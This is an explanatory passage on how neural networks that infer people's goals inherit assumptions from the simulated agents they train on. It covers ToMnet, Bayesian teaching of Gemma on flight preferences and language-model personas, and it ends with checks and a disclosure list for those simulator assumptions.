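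ToMnet received four past episodes of an agent before predicting how that agent would behave in a new maze. Its input did not include the kind of agent, but its predictions suited each kind. It predicted that sighted agents without memory would take whatever objects they came across, and that those with memory would explore and look for the subgoal.

ToMnet also revealed a division that the researchers had not known about. Its descriptions of the sighted agents without memory fell into two clusters, and comparing the predictions for each cluster showed that one group explored clockwise and the other anticlockwise. Each agent had learned during training to follow the walls, keeping them always on its left or always on its right, which is a classic way to explore a maze without memory.

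A designer listing error styles could easily have left out wall-following. The agents had other unplanned habits. Those with larger windows were often slow to react when their favourite object suddenly appeared beside them, while those with a 3-by-3 window reacted at once. Rabinowitz and colleagues suggest that an agent with a small window has more reason to learn a quick response because it may lose sight of the object after a single step, but they did not test this systematically.

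The agents learned these habits under conditions the researchers chose. The researchers decided which agents had no memory, and wall-following is sensible only for an agent that can't remember where it has been. To encourage exploration, they also gave the agents a small bonus for varied behaviour, equal to 0.005 times the entropy of their choices. For a single choice, the rule that maximises reward plus this bonus is the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 200$. Each move reduced these agents' reward by 0.005, so under that rule an agent choosing between two routes that differed by two moves would take the longer one about 12% of the time. The real agents made many choices in a row and did not reach the optimum, so this is only a rough guide to their behaviour.

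Selecting agents by reward added another assumption about rationality. For every combination of window size, memory and network depth, Rabinowitz and colleagues trained agents from 33 seeds and kept the 20 with the highest average reward. This makes sense if the aim is a population of competent agents, but an observer network trained on that population has no examples of the 13 worst learners from each combination.

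The proportions of the unplanned habits depend partly on luck. If each seed is equally likely to produce a left-hand or a right-hand wall-follower, ten seeds will split seven to three or more unevenly about a third of the time. The resulting ratio becomes part of the network's prior, even though nobody chose it.

The 120 training agents came from only 30 separately trained networks, because the researchers produced the four favourites by swapping objects. As a result, every habit occurs equally often with every favourite. If people's habits are related to what they want, an observer network can't learn that relation from this population.

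Training on so few networks may encourage memorising. A version of ToMnet that saw only the current episode had a log loss of 0.83 when predicting the next actions of the training agents and 0.98 for new agents, so it had probably learned some quirks of individual networks. The gap almost disappeared in the full version, which also saw past episodes.

### Labels for trained agents

ToMnet was trained on what these agents did, and the researchers used the favourite object only to colour points in their plots. A designer who wanted goal labels would naturally take them from the training reward. Any behaviour the reward doesn't specify, such as wall-following, would then count as part of the planner.

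The training reward may not describe what an agent has learned to pursue. If the blue object were in the same corner of every training maze, an agent rewarded for reaching it could learn to go to that corner instead, and its goal label would still be the blue object. Random object positions prevent this confusion, but the designer has to anticipate each confusion of this kind.

Hand-written agents can supply more detailed labels. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution*, programmed 32 agents that had to pick up a key and take it to a door of their preferred colour. The agents differed in colour preference, field of view and search strategy. Half wandered at random until they saw what they wanted, and the other half guessed where it was, went to look and guessed again if wrong. At every step, an agent's program was either finding an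 object, going to it or picking it up, and the simulator recorded this state as the agent's intention. A network trained by trial and error has no such variable to record, so a designer who switches to trained agents loses this label.

Nguyen and colleagues also tested training the observer on one type of agent at a time, which could easily happen with agents that are hard to produce or with real people. When each training batch mixed all 32 types, ToMnet identified the intentions of the random wanderers 88% of the time. When the types came in sequence and never returned, its accuracy fell to 53% if the wanderers came last and 37% if they came first. For the agents that searched by guessing, accuracy fell from 76% to 47% if they came last and 53% if they came first, so forgetting earlier agents can't be the whole explanation. The proof that training leads to Bayes' rule assumes that every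 example comes from the same fixed mixture, which is not true of a sequence like this.

### Models fitted to people

A model fitted to human data should make mistakes more like people's than any of these agents do. One way to fit one is to train a network to imitate people, as Hong and colleagues did with ten players of their spacecraft-landing game. The resulting policy misjudges gravity much as the players did, without anyone having to specify that error. Another way is to take a psychological model, such as Straub and colleagues' model of people with different costs and perceptual precision, and estimate its settings for each volunteer. A designer could then generate new simulated people with similar settings.

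Both methods make the simulated behaviour more realistic, but neither determines what the simulated people want. Fitting a complete simulator to recorded behaviours $\tau_1, \dots, \tau_n$ usually means making this sum as large as possible:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sum_{g,b,k} p(g,b,k)\, p(\tau_i \mid g,b,k).$$

The inner sum includes the probability of every combination of goal, beliefs and planner that could have produced the behaviour. Two simulators that give each behaviour the same total probability fit the data equally well, even if they divide that total differently between goals. Data from more volunteers would make the estimate of the total more accurate but would not help determine how to divide it between goals.

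A network that only imitates people has no goal variable, so its label must come from another source. In the landing game, that source can be the landing pad, as long as the players were trying to land there. A psychological model has variables for what people want, but their meaning depends on the rest of the model. Straub and colleagues' simulated people always take the best action given their costs and beliefs, so any other kind of bias in a real person can appear in the fitted model only as an unusual cost, belief or level of precision.

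Questionnaires are another source of labels. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, asked 500 people to rate their preferences for a flight's departure time, duration, number of stops and price. Each person then made five choices, each among three flights. The researchers told them to follow their stated preferences and made them think for at least 30 seconds before each choice. Even so, only about 60% of the choices matched the stated preferences, compared with the 33% expected from random choice.

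Two designers could build different simulators from these records. The first treats the questionnaire answers as what people really want and the mismatched choices as mistakes. Simulated people who follow their ratings 40% of the time and otherwise choose at random would match those ratings 60% of the time, as the real people did. The second designer infers what each person wants from their choices and treats the questionnaire as unreliable. If someone says that price matters most but keeps choosing short, expensive flights, a network trained in the first simulator would tend to infer that they want cheap flights, while one trained in the second would infer that they want short ones.

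Some of the mismatches may come from a coarse rating scale rather than from mistakes or false reports. Qiu and colleagues turned each rating into one of five weights and assumed that people add up the weighted features. Suppose that one flight has a price of 0.2 and a duration of 0.6, on scales from 0 to 1, and another has a price of 0.5 and a duration of 0.2. For someone who gave both features the strongest rating, the formula adds the two numbers and predicts a choice of the second flight, which has the lower total (0.7 against 0.8). A person who feels strongly about both but cares twice as much about price would choose the first (1.0 against 1.2). The questionnaire can't record this difference, so the formula would count a sensible choice as inconsistent.

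### Simulated travellers

The 500 volunteers were there to test language models that Qiu and colleagues had trained on much simpler simulated travellers. Each traveller $\theta$ is a set of four weights, one for each feature of a flight, and each weight can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The researchers left out the traveller with no preferences at all, which leaves 624, all equally common. A traveller always chooses the flight $o$ with the highest value of

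$$r(o; \theta) = \sum_{j=1}^{4} \theta_j\, \phi_j(o),$$

where $\phi_j(o)$ is the flight's value on feature $j$. Ties are broken at random, and there are no other errors.

With so few possible travellers, the researchers could also build an exact Bayesian observer, the Bayesian Assistant. It starts with equal probabilities for all 624 travellers, rules out those who would have chosen differently, and recommends a flight based on the average weights of the rest. After five rounds, it correctly predicted a traveller's choice among new flights 81% of the time. Gemma 2, a small open language model from Google, was correct 37% of the time before further training.

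Qiu and colleagues then trained Gemma in two ways, using ten conversations with each traveller. In "oracle teaching", the model learned to reproduce the traveller's actual choices. In "Bayesian teaching", it learned to reproduce the Assistant's recommendations, including wrong ones from early on, when the Assistant had little information about the traveller. Oracle teaching raised accuracy after five rounds to 61%, and Bayesian teaching raised it to 76%. Adding random mistakes to the oracle's answers gave only 45%, so the Assistant's mistakes helped because they were reasonable guesses.

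In theory, a network with enough capacity and data would learn the Bayesian answer from the travellers' choices alone, but in this experiment, having a program do the inference first helped. Bayesian teaching combines the two approaches to goal inference. A researcher writes an inverse-planning observer with an explicit prior and planner, and a network learns to copy it.

This arrangement also allowed the researchers to change the prior without changing the travellers. They trained Gemma on three versions of the Assistant, each with a different prior, and tested it on travellers who were still equally common:

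| The Assistant's prior | Gemma's accuracy after one round | Gemma's accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| All travellers equally likely | 57% | 76% |
| Gemma's own initial beliefs about travellers | 51% | 71% |
| The opposite of those beliefs | 50% | 66% |

The correct prior gave the best results, but even the worst-performing prior gave far better results than no training. The difference between the first and last rows grew from 7 to 10 points, even though more evidence about a traveller should normally reduce the effect of a wrong prior. Five choices may not be enough to overcome a strongly peaked prior, or Gemma may have learned to rely on the prior more than the Assistant did.

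Some of what Gemma learned didn't depend on flights. In an online shop with real products, its accuracy rose from 54% to 73% after Bayesian teaching on flights, compared with 84% after training on the shop itself. The flight population contained no information about shirts or beds, so the improvement must have come from a more general skill, such as paying attention to a customer's earlier choices.

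*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) keeps the explicit teacher, uses the same travellers and choice rule, and adds tests in which one or three of the five choices are random. The Gemma model with Bayesian teaching matched the Assistant's recommendations 84% of the time, against 69% for the model with oracle teaching. One random choice did not significantly change either model's agreement with the Assistant, but three lowered it for both. These figures measure how well the models copied the Assistant, whose assumptions about travellers could still be wrong for people.

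*Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, also from 2026, describes a teacher with a softer choice rule. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a language model to recommend films by imitating a program that asks users to compare pairs of films. The program assumes the Bradley–Terry rule, under which a user prefers film $A$ to film $B$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{u(A)}}{e^{u(A)} + e^{u(B)}},$$

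where $u$ is how much the user values each film. This is the Boltzmann formula for two options with $\beta = 1$. The program chooses the question that it expects to be most informative, but it calculates this from its own model of users. It therefore has no reason to ask a question that would reveal a bias missing from that model.

### Real travellers

The strict choice rule causes problems when the users are people. If a choice contradicts a set of weights, the Bayesian Assistant permanently assigns those weights a probability of zero. If each choice had an independent 60% chance of matching a person's stated preferences, 92% of people would make at least one contradictory choice in five, and the Assistant would rule out the preferences they had stated.

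The Assistant and the Gemma model with Bayesian teaching both did worse with the 500 volunteers than with simulated travellers, but this Gemma model did better than the Assistant it had learned from. The same happened with simulated travellers who made the wrong choice 10% to 60% of the time. Qiu and colleagues see this as an advantage of networks over explicit models. Gemma had learned only an approximation of the Assistant's rule, and with it Gemma can apparently recover from a contradictory choice. However, the comparison is with an Assistant that makes no allowance for mistakes, and a Bayesian observer with a Boltzmann rule would also have tolerated them.

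The proportions were unrealistic too. All 624 simulated travellers were equally common, so 40% preferred more expensive flights, whereas most of the volunteers said they preferred cheaper ones. Only 6.4% of the simulated travellers wanted cheaper, shorter flights with fewer stops, and just as many wanted more expensive, longer flights with more stops. Without any extra training, Gemma's predictions already partly reflected what travellers usually want, and they matched the volunteers' choices about 60% of the time. Its accuracy was about the same for simulated travellers whose preferences matched a volunteer's.

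Qiu and colleagues also tested the models on flights the volunteers hadn't seen, using the volunteers' stated preferences to decide which answer was right. The original Gemma did best before seeing any choices but got worse as it saw more. The model with Bayesian teaching improved and ended up ahead. Training on simulated travellers whose preferences were equally common seems to have taught Gemma to learn from people's choices but weakened its useful expectations about people. A designer could try to keep both by generating simulated travellers in the proportions that people report, though this would again rely on the questionnaire for the labels.

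### Personas written by a language model

Four weights are enough to describe what someone wants in a flight, but not what they want in an answer to an open-ended question, where they may care about tone, level of detail or their own circumstances. In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) used language models to create synthetic users with written descriptions, such as "family-oriented", and to generate more than a million preferences between pairs of responses. They trained a model to predict one of a user's preferences from a few others. In one version, the model first writes a description of the user, and training rewards it for coming close to the original description, which serves as the goal label.

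The training loss differs from the log loss, but it leads to a similar result. Let $h$ measure how much more strongly the trained model favours the first response over the second than the original model did. If the user prefers the first response, the loss is $(h - c)^2$, and if the user prefers the second, it is $(h + c)^2$, where $c$ is a fixed positive number. Now let $p$ be the share of synthetic users with the same past preferences who would prefer the first response. The average loss is lowest at

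$$h = c\,(2p - 1).$$

The ideal model therefore favours a response according to how popular it is among the synthetic users who fit the evidence. The proportions of different users in the synthetic population act as the prior, as the proportions of simulated agents do in a maze.

The prior set by the synthetic users matters a great deal when the model has seen only a few preferences. Singh and colleagues note that $N$ choices between two responses can distinguish at most $2^N$ users. Four choices distinguish at most 16, and telling apart the 1,500 synthetic users in their evaluation would take at least 11. With fewer choices, the model has to infer a user's other preferences from what similar synthetic users wanted.

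A language model decides which response each persona would prefer, so nobody writes a choice rule for these users. But Singh and colleagues did make the users more consistent. If a persona was too vague to produce a clear preference, they refined its description until it did. They found that both consistency and variety among the users were crucial for the method to work with real people. The refinement also makes people with weak preferences rare in the simulated population. A model trained on this population may then infer a definite preference from an answer that a real person gave almost at random.

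People preferred responses personalised by this method to those of an unpersonalised model 70% of the time. With synthetic users, the win rate was 87%, but that is an average over three kinds of task, while the human test covered only question answering. The human result is good evidence that preferences invented by a language model can help with real users. It is weaker evidence that the model inferred what those users wanted, since people can prefer a response without having the traits the model attributed to them.

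Personas also make the prior harder to correct afterwards by reweighting. Qiu and colleagues' travellers have known proportions, so anyone can calculate the correction. With a collection of written personas, someone would first have to sort the descriptions by goal and count them to find out how common each goal is, and two people could reasonably sort them differently.

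## Checking which assumptions a trained network carries

Someone who receives a trained observer network may know little about the simulated agents it was trained on. Six checks can recover some of this information. One requires only the network, while the others require the simulator, some retraining or a set of real observations. Most of the methods come from other sciences, where researchers train networks on simulated epidemics or reaction times and then apply them to real data.

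### Querying the network with no behaviour

An ideal observer that has seen no past behavior bases its predictions on its prior alone. Rabinowitz and colleagues could read ToMnet's prior directly because some of its training examples contained no past episodes. To repeat this with another network, a user can enter an empty record and a range of new mazes, then compare the network's predictions with the proportions the designer reports for the simulated population.

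Take the earlier population, with a share $r$ of nearest-object agents and four equally common favourites. In a maze where green is nearest, a network that predicts behaviour should give green a probability of

$$r + \frac{1-r}{4}.$$

An answer of 40% therefore means that $r$ is 0.2, and 62.5% means that it is 0.5. A network trained on goal labels gives each colour 25% in both cases, because its answer to an empty record depends only on how common the goals are. To find out how the agents err, the user has to add a short invented record. After one walk to a nearby green object, the label-trained network gives green 62.5% if $r$ is 0.2 and 40% if it is 0.5.

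The check reveals a problem if the network's prior differs from the designer's description, or if it matches the description but nobody would accept it as a prior about people. For example, the designer might say that all four favourites are equally common, while the network gives green a probability of 40% regardless of the maze. The network may have trained on too few agents, or with a loss that gave some labels extra weight.

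The same answer can fit several populations. If green is both the nearest and the leftmost object, 62.5% could mean that 20% of agents take whatever is nearest, or that 10% take the nearest object and another 10% take the leftmost. A maze where green is nearest but not leftmost separates the two, because the answer would be 62.5% for the first population and 75% for the second. But the user has to think of the leftmost habit before they can choose a maze that tests for it.

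Some networks never train on empty records. Doering and colleagues always gave theirs a full set of earlier journeys and shortened only the current path, so its answer to an empty history would mean little. A user who has the simulator can average the network's answers over many simulated agents instead, because the average of the ideal answers is the prior:

$$\sum_{\tau} p(\tau)\, p(g \mid \tau) = p(g).$$

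### Testing every network on every population

The cross-population test that Rabinowitz and colleagues ran on random agents also works for goals. A researcher with several candidate simulators trains one network on each and tests every network on every population. The table gives the ideal results for three values of $r$. Each entry is the average log loss on the agent's favourite after one walk to a nearby green object.

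| Training population | Tested on $r = 0.05$ | Tested on $r = 0.2$ | Tested on $r = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $r = 0.05$ | 0.53 | 1.26 | 1.94 |
| $r = 0.2$ | 0.68 | 1.07 | 1.44 |
| $r = 0.5$ | 1.01 | 1.18 | 1.33 |

Comparisons along a row can mislead. The network trained at 0.5 has a lower loss on the 0.05 population than on its own, but only because favourites are easier to infer when few agents take whatever is nearest. A network trained on the 0.05 population would reach 0.53 on it. It is more useful to compare networks by how far their loss exceeds the lowest loss in the same column. This excess is at most 0.61 for the network trained at 0.05, 0.48 for the one trained at 0.5 and 0.15 for the one trained at 0.2. A designer who wants to limit the worst case but can't tell which population is most like real people should therefore choose 0.2.

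A large excess means the network's answers depend on an assumption the designer should be able to defend. The researcher should tabulate losses on actions and goals separately, because Shah and colleagues found that the observer with the best predictions recovered almost none of the reward.

The table compares simulators only with one another. If every simulator assumes that favourites never change, every network carries that assumption and no entry reveals it. If two simulators produce the same moves with opposite labels, the network trained on each does very badly on the other's labels, but the table gives no reason to prefer either simulator.

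### Comparing rival networks on the same behaviour

Real behaviour comes without goal labels, so researchers can't calculate a label loss for it. They can still train networks on simulators with different assumptions, give each network the same walk and report how much the inferred goals differ. Statisticians call this a sensitivity analysis, and it usually requires a new calculation each time an assumption changes.

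Elsemüller, Olischläger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity-Aware Amortized Bayesian Inference*, avoid most of that cost by training one network under many assumptions. For each training example, their program first draws a setting $c$, which can stand for a prior or for a whole simulator. It then generates an example under that setting and gives the network $c$ along with the data. In the notation of goal inference, training minimises

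$$\mathbb{E}_{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{(g,\tau) \mid c}\bigl[-\log q_\theta(g \mid \tau, c)\bigr].$$

After training, the user keeps the behaviour $\tau$ fixed and changes $c$. This extends the use of $r$ as an input, because $c$ can also select the planner. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortized inference, includes the same technique.

In a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic, a network trained for a range of priors was almost as accurate as one trained for a single prior, with an average error of 5.53 against 5.42. Elsemüller and colleagues estimate that checking 1,000 priors would take 26 minutes with this shared network and almost four days (5,557 minutes) with separate ones. They expect sharing to help less if the simulators behave very differently, and recommend a larger network and more simulations in that case.

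In a second experiment, the researchers estimated when global warming would reach 1.5°C. Their estimate depended on which climate model had produced the training data, but hardly at all on the emission scenario or the prior. Varying only the prior would have missed the main source of disagreement. The equivalent mistake in goal inference would be to vary how common each favourite is while keeping a single planner.

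Networks can also disagree for reasons unrelated to their assumptions. In a third experiment, Elsemüller and colleagues compared four models of how people make quick decisions. They trained 20 identically configured networks, changed the prior in 81 ways and resampled the human data 100 times, which gave 162,000 results. The networks were nearly perfect on simulated data but disagreed strongly on the human data. Changing the prior or resampling the data had much less effect. The researchers concluded that the real data differed from what the simulators produce, a problem known as a simulation gap. A designer should therefore train several copies of the network on each simulator and report the disagreement between copies separately.

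The next table uses invented numbers to illustrate how to read such a report. The agents in the first simulator make random slips, those in the second plan only a few steps ahead, and those in the third overlook some objects. The three middle columns give the probability that green is the agent's favourite, averaged over five copies of each network.

| Observed walk (invented numbers) | Random slips | Short planning | Overlooked objects | Spread between simulators | Largest spread between copies |
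|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes close to all three other objects, then takes green | 97% | 98% | 94% | 4 points | 2 points |
| Takes green, which is nearest | 90% | 45% | 70% | 45 points | 3 points |
| Circles the maze twice, then takes green | 88% | 52% | 61% | 36 points | 38 points |

The inference from the first walk hardly depends on the choice of simulator. For the second walk, networks trained on the same simulator give similar answers, but networks trained on different simulators do not, so the answer comes largely from the designer's view of how people err. For the third walk, networks trained on the same simulator differ by up to 38 points. They are probably extrapolating, and the differences between simulators can't be attributed to the simulators' assumptions.

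Elsemüller and colleagues also distinguish a change in the numbers from a change in the conclusion. Suppose an assistant fetches the green object whenever the probability that it is the goal is above 50%. After the first walk, the assistant would fetch the object under all three simulators. After the second, it would do so under only two, and a user would want to know that the decision depends on the simulator.

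If the answers vary widely across simulators, the assumptions matter. Agreement doesn't show that the assumptions are right, because all the simulators may share a mistake. At least one rival simulator should produce the same moves with different labels, for instance by attributing them to short-sightedness instead of a dislike of walking. This comparison shows how much of an answer depends on the labels, but not which labels to use.

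### Leaving out whole error styles

A test on new individuals usually draws them from the same kinds of agent as the training set. A harder test leaves out a whole error style. With five styles, a researcher trains five networks, each on a different set of four, and tests each network on the style left out of its training. The researcher then compares the results with those of a network trained on all five.

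Suppose the training population leaves out nearest-object agents, and its agents go for their favourite of four colours 97% of the time and otherwise pick another colour at random. After one walk to the nearest object, which is green, the ideal network assigns a 97% probability to green being the favourite. Green is the favourite of only a quarter of the omitted agents, so the average log loss on them is 3.46, compared with 1.39 for guessing equally among the four colours. If the training population had been 20% nearest-object agents and 80% agents that always go for their favourite, the loss on the nearest-object agents would have been 1.68. That is still worse than guessing, because one walk doesn't reveal that an agent belongs to this minority, but the network would be less confident in its mistakes.

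Leaving out whole styles can also expose shortcuts, simple rules that give the right answers without the intended reasoning. In *Mind the gap*, Aru, Labash and colleagues (2022) describe an experiment in which an artificial agent learned to take food only when a dominant agent could not see it. This looks like taking another's perspective, but a rule based on the dominant agent's position and orientation would be enough. They suggest that a network might also pass simulated false-belief tests by using positions and distances, but don't claim that any particular network did so. Such a rule would still work for new individuals in the same kind of maze, but might fail on a new error style.

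Two public benchmarks from 2021, based on experiments with infants, test observers on new scenarios. In the Baby Intuitions Benchmark, by Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, an observer watches an agent behave consistently, then judges which of two new outcomes is less expected. Neural networks modelled on ToMnet did not show the expectations that infants have. AGENT, by Shu, Bhandwaldar and colleagues, covers preferences, efficient movement, hidden obstacles and the balance of costs and rewards, and its tests include scenarios left out of training. On AGENT, a ToMnet-style network generalised less well than an inverse planner with built-in knowledge of objects and physics. In 2022, Zhi-Xuan, Gothoskar and colleagues reported near-perfect accuracy on most of the Baby Intuitions tasks with another inverse planner, which had explicit priors over agents' goals and dispositions.

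These results favour written assumptions over learned ones, at least for small networks of that period. But an observer scores higher on the benchmarks if it expects agents to move efficiently and keep the same preferences. A network trained on agents that often take detours could score badly because of its different prior, even if that prior suited some real people better.

Tests that leave out an error style can only use styles that someone has already described, so success on five known styles is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on a sixth. Aru and colleagues doubt that harder tasks alone can prevent shortcuts, and recommend examining what the network represents internally.

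### Detecting behaviour that is unusual for the simulator

If an agent behaves unlike anything in the simulated population, the network still gives an answer. Schmitt, Bürkner and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Model Misspecification in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Neural Networks*, add a warning for such cases. Their system has one network $h$ that summarises the data in a short list of numbers and another that makes the inference from the summary. Training minimises

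$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[-\log q(g \mid h(\tau))\bigr] + \gamma\, \mathrm{MMD}^2\bigl[h(\tau),\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\bigr],$$

again in the notation of goal inference. The first term is the usual log loss. The second pushes the summaries of simulated data towards a standard bell curve, and $\gamma$ sets its weight. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two groups of summaries. For groups with members $y$ and $z$,

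$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y') + \mathbb{E}\,k(z,z') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(y,z),$$

where $k$ is a measure of similarity. If members of different groups are as similar as members of the same group, the result is zero.

After training, the user summarises a set of real records and measures the distance between those summaries and a large set of simulated ones. The user then repeats this with many simulated sets of the same size. If the real distance is larger than 95% of the simulated distances, the test flags a mismatch. It needs no real examples during training and no labels for the real data.

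Schmitt and colleagues tested the method on a model of reaction times, in which people gather evidence until they reach a threshold. They replaced 10% of the simulated responses with fast guesses, very slow responses or a mix of both. The table shows the typical error in the inferred traits and the distance from the training data, both measured with MMD.

| Responses | Error in the inferred traits | Distance from the training data |
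|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| 10% very slow | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| 10% fast or slow | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| 10% fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The warning grew with the error, which is what a user needs. The error here is the distance between the network's answer and the exact Bayesian answer under the simulator's assumptions. The test can therefore show when the network departs from those assumptions, but it doesn't measure how far the network or the simulator is from a real person's traits.

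The test is also more reliable with more records. An experiment on an epidemic model removed one component at a time, with the test's false alarm rate set to 5%. From a single time series, the test detected the three altered models 99.8%, 79% and 63% of the time. With five series, it detected all three almost every time. Similarly, walks from many people would give more reliable warnings than one walk by one person.

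The summary also has to keep the relevant information. In a simple problem with two unknown averages, a two-number summary was enough for the inference but didn't show changes in how widely the data were scattered. A four-number summary made these changes detectable, but they then harmed the network's inferences more. In a maze, a summary that records only which object an agent took can't show that the agent zigzagged on the way.

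A person who always takes the nearest object might take green, blue, pink and orange in four successive mazes. That record should trigger a warning, because a simulator whose agents go to their favourite object but slip 3% of the time produces it about once in a million records, compared with 22% for four walks to green. But if green is nearest in all four mazes, the same person walks to green four times and triggers no warning.

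### Adapting the network to real behaviour

Once a test has found a simulation gap, researchers may want to train the network to handle it. *Does Unsupervised Domain Adaptation Improve the Robustness of Amortized Bayesian Inference?* (Elsemüller, Pratz et al., 2025) distinguishes three aims of such methods: computing the assumed model's answer more accurately, applying the model to cleaned-up data, and changing the prior.

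Elsemüller and colleagues tested methods that make the summaries of real and simulated data more alike, which in effect cleans up the data. In one experiment, a network had to restore blurred images of handwritten digits. When the researchers turned 10% of the pixels black or white, one such method reduced the error from 0.326 to 0.207. When the digits came from a different collection, so that the prior was wrong, the same method increased the error from 0.252 to 0.344. The researchers explain that ignoring data that conflict with the model leaves less evidence to correct a bad prior. In another experiment, an adapted network failed badly on the altered data but still did well on simulated data, so testing it in the simulator would not have revealed the problem.

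This kind of adaptation could be harmful in goal inference. If the simulator has no agents that take the nearest object, a person's habit of doing so looks like contamination. A network trained to ignore contamination would treat that person as one of the simulated agents, discarding the evidence that the person differs from them.

Mishra, Habermann and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Amortized Bayesian Inference with Self-Consistency Losses on Unlabeled Data*, pursue the first aim, a more accurate answer under the assumed model. By Bayes' rule, the ratio

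$$\frac{p(\tau \mid g)\,p(g)}{q(g \mid \tau)}$$

is the same for every goal if the network's answer $q$ is correct. Their method therefore penalises variation in the logarithm of this ratio, which it can do on real data without labels. In the earlier example, half of the agents want orange, and the other half want blue but walk to orange one time in five. After a walk to orange, the top of the ratio is therefore 0.5 for orange and 0.1 for blue. If the network answers 50% for each, the ratios are 1 and 0.2, and the penalty pushes it to change. At 83% and 17%, both ratios are 0.6.

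The improvement can be large. In a simple test problem, as few as four unlabelled observations clearly helped, and the network stayed accurate on data far from its training examples. The method works best when the user has a formula for $p(\tau \mid g)$, which complicated planners rarely provide. A second network can estimate it, but the gains are smaller. Mishra and colleagues stress that the method still moves the network towards the assumed model's answer. In the example, it would move the network towards 83% for a real person too, even if that person walked to orange for a reason the simulator leaves out.

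Other recent methods would be harder to use for goal inference. According to *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation* (2026), many robust methods give up amortization, so they need more computation for each new dataset. *Preconditioned Robust Neural Posterior Estimation for Misspecified Simulators* (2026) concentrates training on simulations that resemble the observed data, and reports better accuracy in two artificial examples and one real example. *MA-SBI* (2026) uses side information, such as a text description, to correct an observation before the network receives it. It contrasts this with methods that learn the correction from real cases with known answers, which for goal inference would have to be people whose goals were already known.

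### Reading the code for what it labels a want

Some assumptions are easier to find in the simulator's code than in the network. A reader can check whether the code stores each trait that affects the agents' moves as a reward, a belief or part of the planner, and which variable it saves as the label. The reader can then consider whether the trait could reasonably have been stored elsewhere, as with the penalty of 0.5 per move in ToMnet's maze.

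Variable names can be misleading. In the pedestrian simulator of Doering and colleagues, "intention" means the place where the journey ends, so a pedestrian can't intend to go somewhere and give up on the way. The preference label for a place is the probability of choosing its category times the probability of choosing the place within that category. It leaves out false beliefs about closures, so it describes where a pedestrian would go if everything seemed open. Doering and colleagues explain this clearly, but a user who saw only the label's name, "desire", could easily take it to mean more.

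To supplement the reading, the researcher can run an agent, change only its goal, and run it again in the same mazes with the same random numbers. If no move changes in any maze, the agent's behaviour cannot reveal that part of its label. This would be true of one agent in five in the population with $r = 0.2$. For those agents, the network's report can only reflect how common each favourite is among agents that behave the same way.

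Reading the simulator's code produces a list of design decisions to debate rather than a score. If the agents are trained networks or language-model personas, the code doesn't spell out how they plan, so the reader has to examine the training rewards, the prompts and the rules for discarding agents. The code also doesn't show how much of the simulator the goal-inference network has learned.

### Circular scores and ordinary behaviour

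If one simulator supplies both the training labels and the test labels, a good score shows only that the network has learned that simulator's rules. Doering and colleagues tested their network by editing its estimates of what pedestrians want and believe. When they replaced the preferences with those for another activity, the predictions moved towards places suited to that activity. When they changed the estimated beliefs to mark a place as closed, it became a less likely destination, though the effect was complex. The simulator defines the right answer in both cases, because its agents choose by preference and avoid places they believe are closed.

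Such a test is still useful because it can show that the network has not learned how the simulated pedestrians choose. The network would fail if it gave a high probability to a place marked as closed in the edited beliefs. A perfect response would show that the network had copied the simulator's rule, but it would be no evidence that real people follow that rule.

An experiment could partly avoid this circularity by controlling what people believe. A researcher could tell half the volunteers that a café is closed, then see whether the network's belief estimates differ between the two halves. The researcher would know the belief from the experiment instead of the simulator, provided the volunteers trusted the announcement. What people want is harder to control, because offering a reward creates a known goal only if the person cares about it.

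Wrong labels on ordinary behaviour are harder still to detect. The probability of a goal and a behaviour splits into two factors:

$$p(g, \tau) = p(\tau)\, p(g \mid \tau).$$

A test for unusual behaviour examines only the first factor, so it cannot detect a change to the second, such as when a designer relabels agents without changing their moves. Suppose that most people in an office take the nearest snack, and that the simulator contains the same proportion of agents who do so, all labelled as wanting that snack. Every walk will look typical, copies of the network will agree, and losses on simulated agents will be low, even if half of these people would have preferred something else. Comparing the network with one trained on different labels would expose the disagreement, but only if someone had thought to train the second network.

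### What to disclose about the simulated population

Doering and colleagues already publish many of their assumptions, including fixed beliefs and near-shortest routes. Anyone who publishes a goal-inference network should disclose at least the following:

- The code that generates the agents. If the agents are trained networks or personas, this includes their rewards or prompts, the number trained separately and the rule for discarding some of them.
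- Every goal, belief and error style in the population, with its share and any tendency for particular ones to occur together.
- The environments, and how often two kinds of agent behave identically in them.
- The variable behind each label, and any trait that the designer could reasonably have moved between the reward, the beliefs and the planner.
- Any weights in the training loss that change the probabilities the network reports.
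- The network's answers to an empty record and to a few very short ones.
- Losses on error styles left out of training, with separate figures for actions and goals.
- The spread of answers between rival simulators on the same real behaviour, including at least one rival that differs only in its labels, and the spread between copies of the same network.
- The share of real records that a test flags as unusual for the simulator, and what the network reports in those cases.
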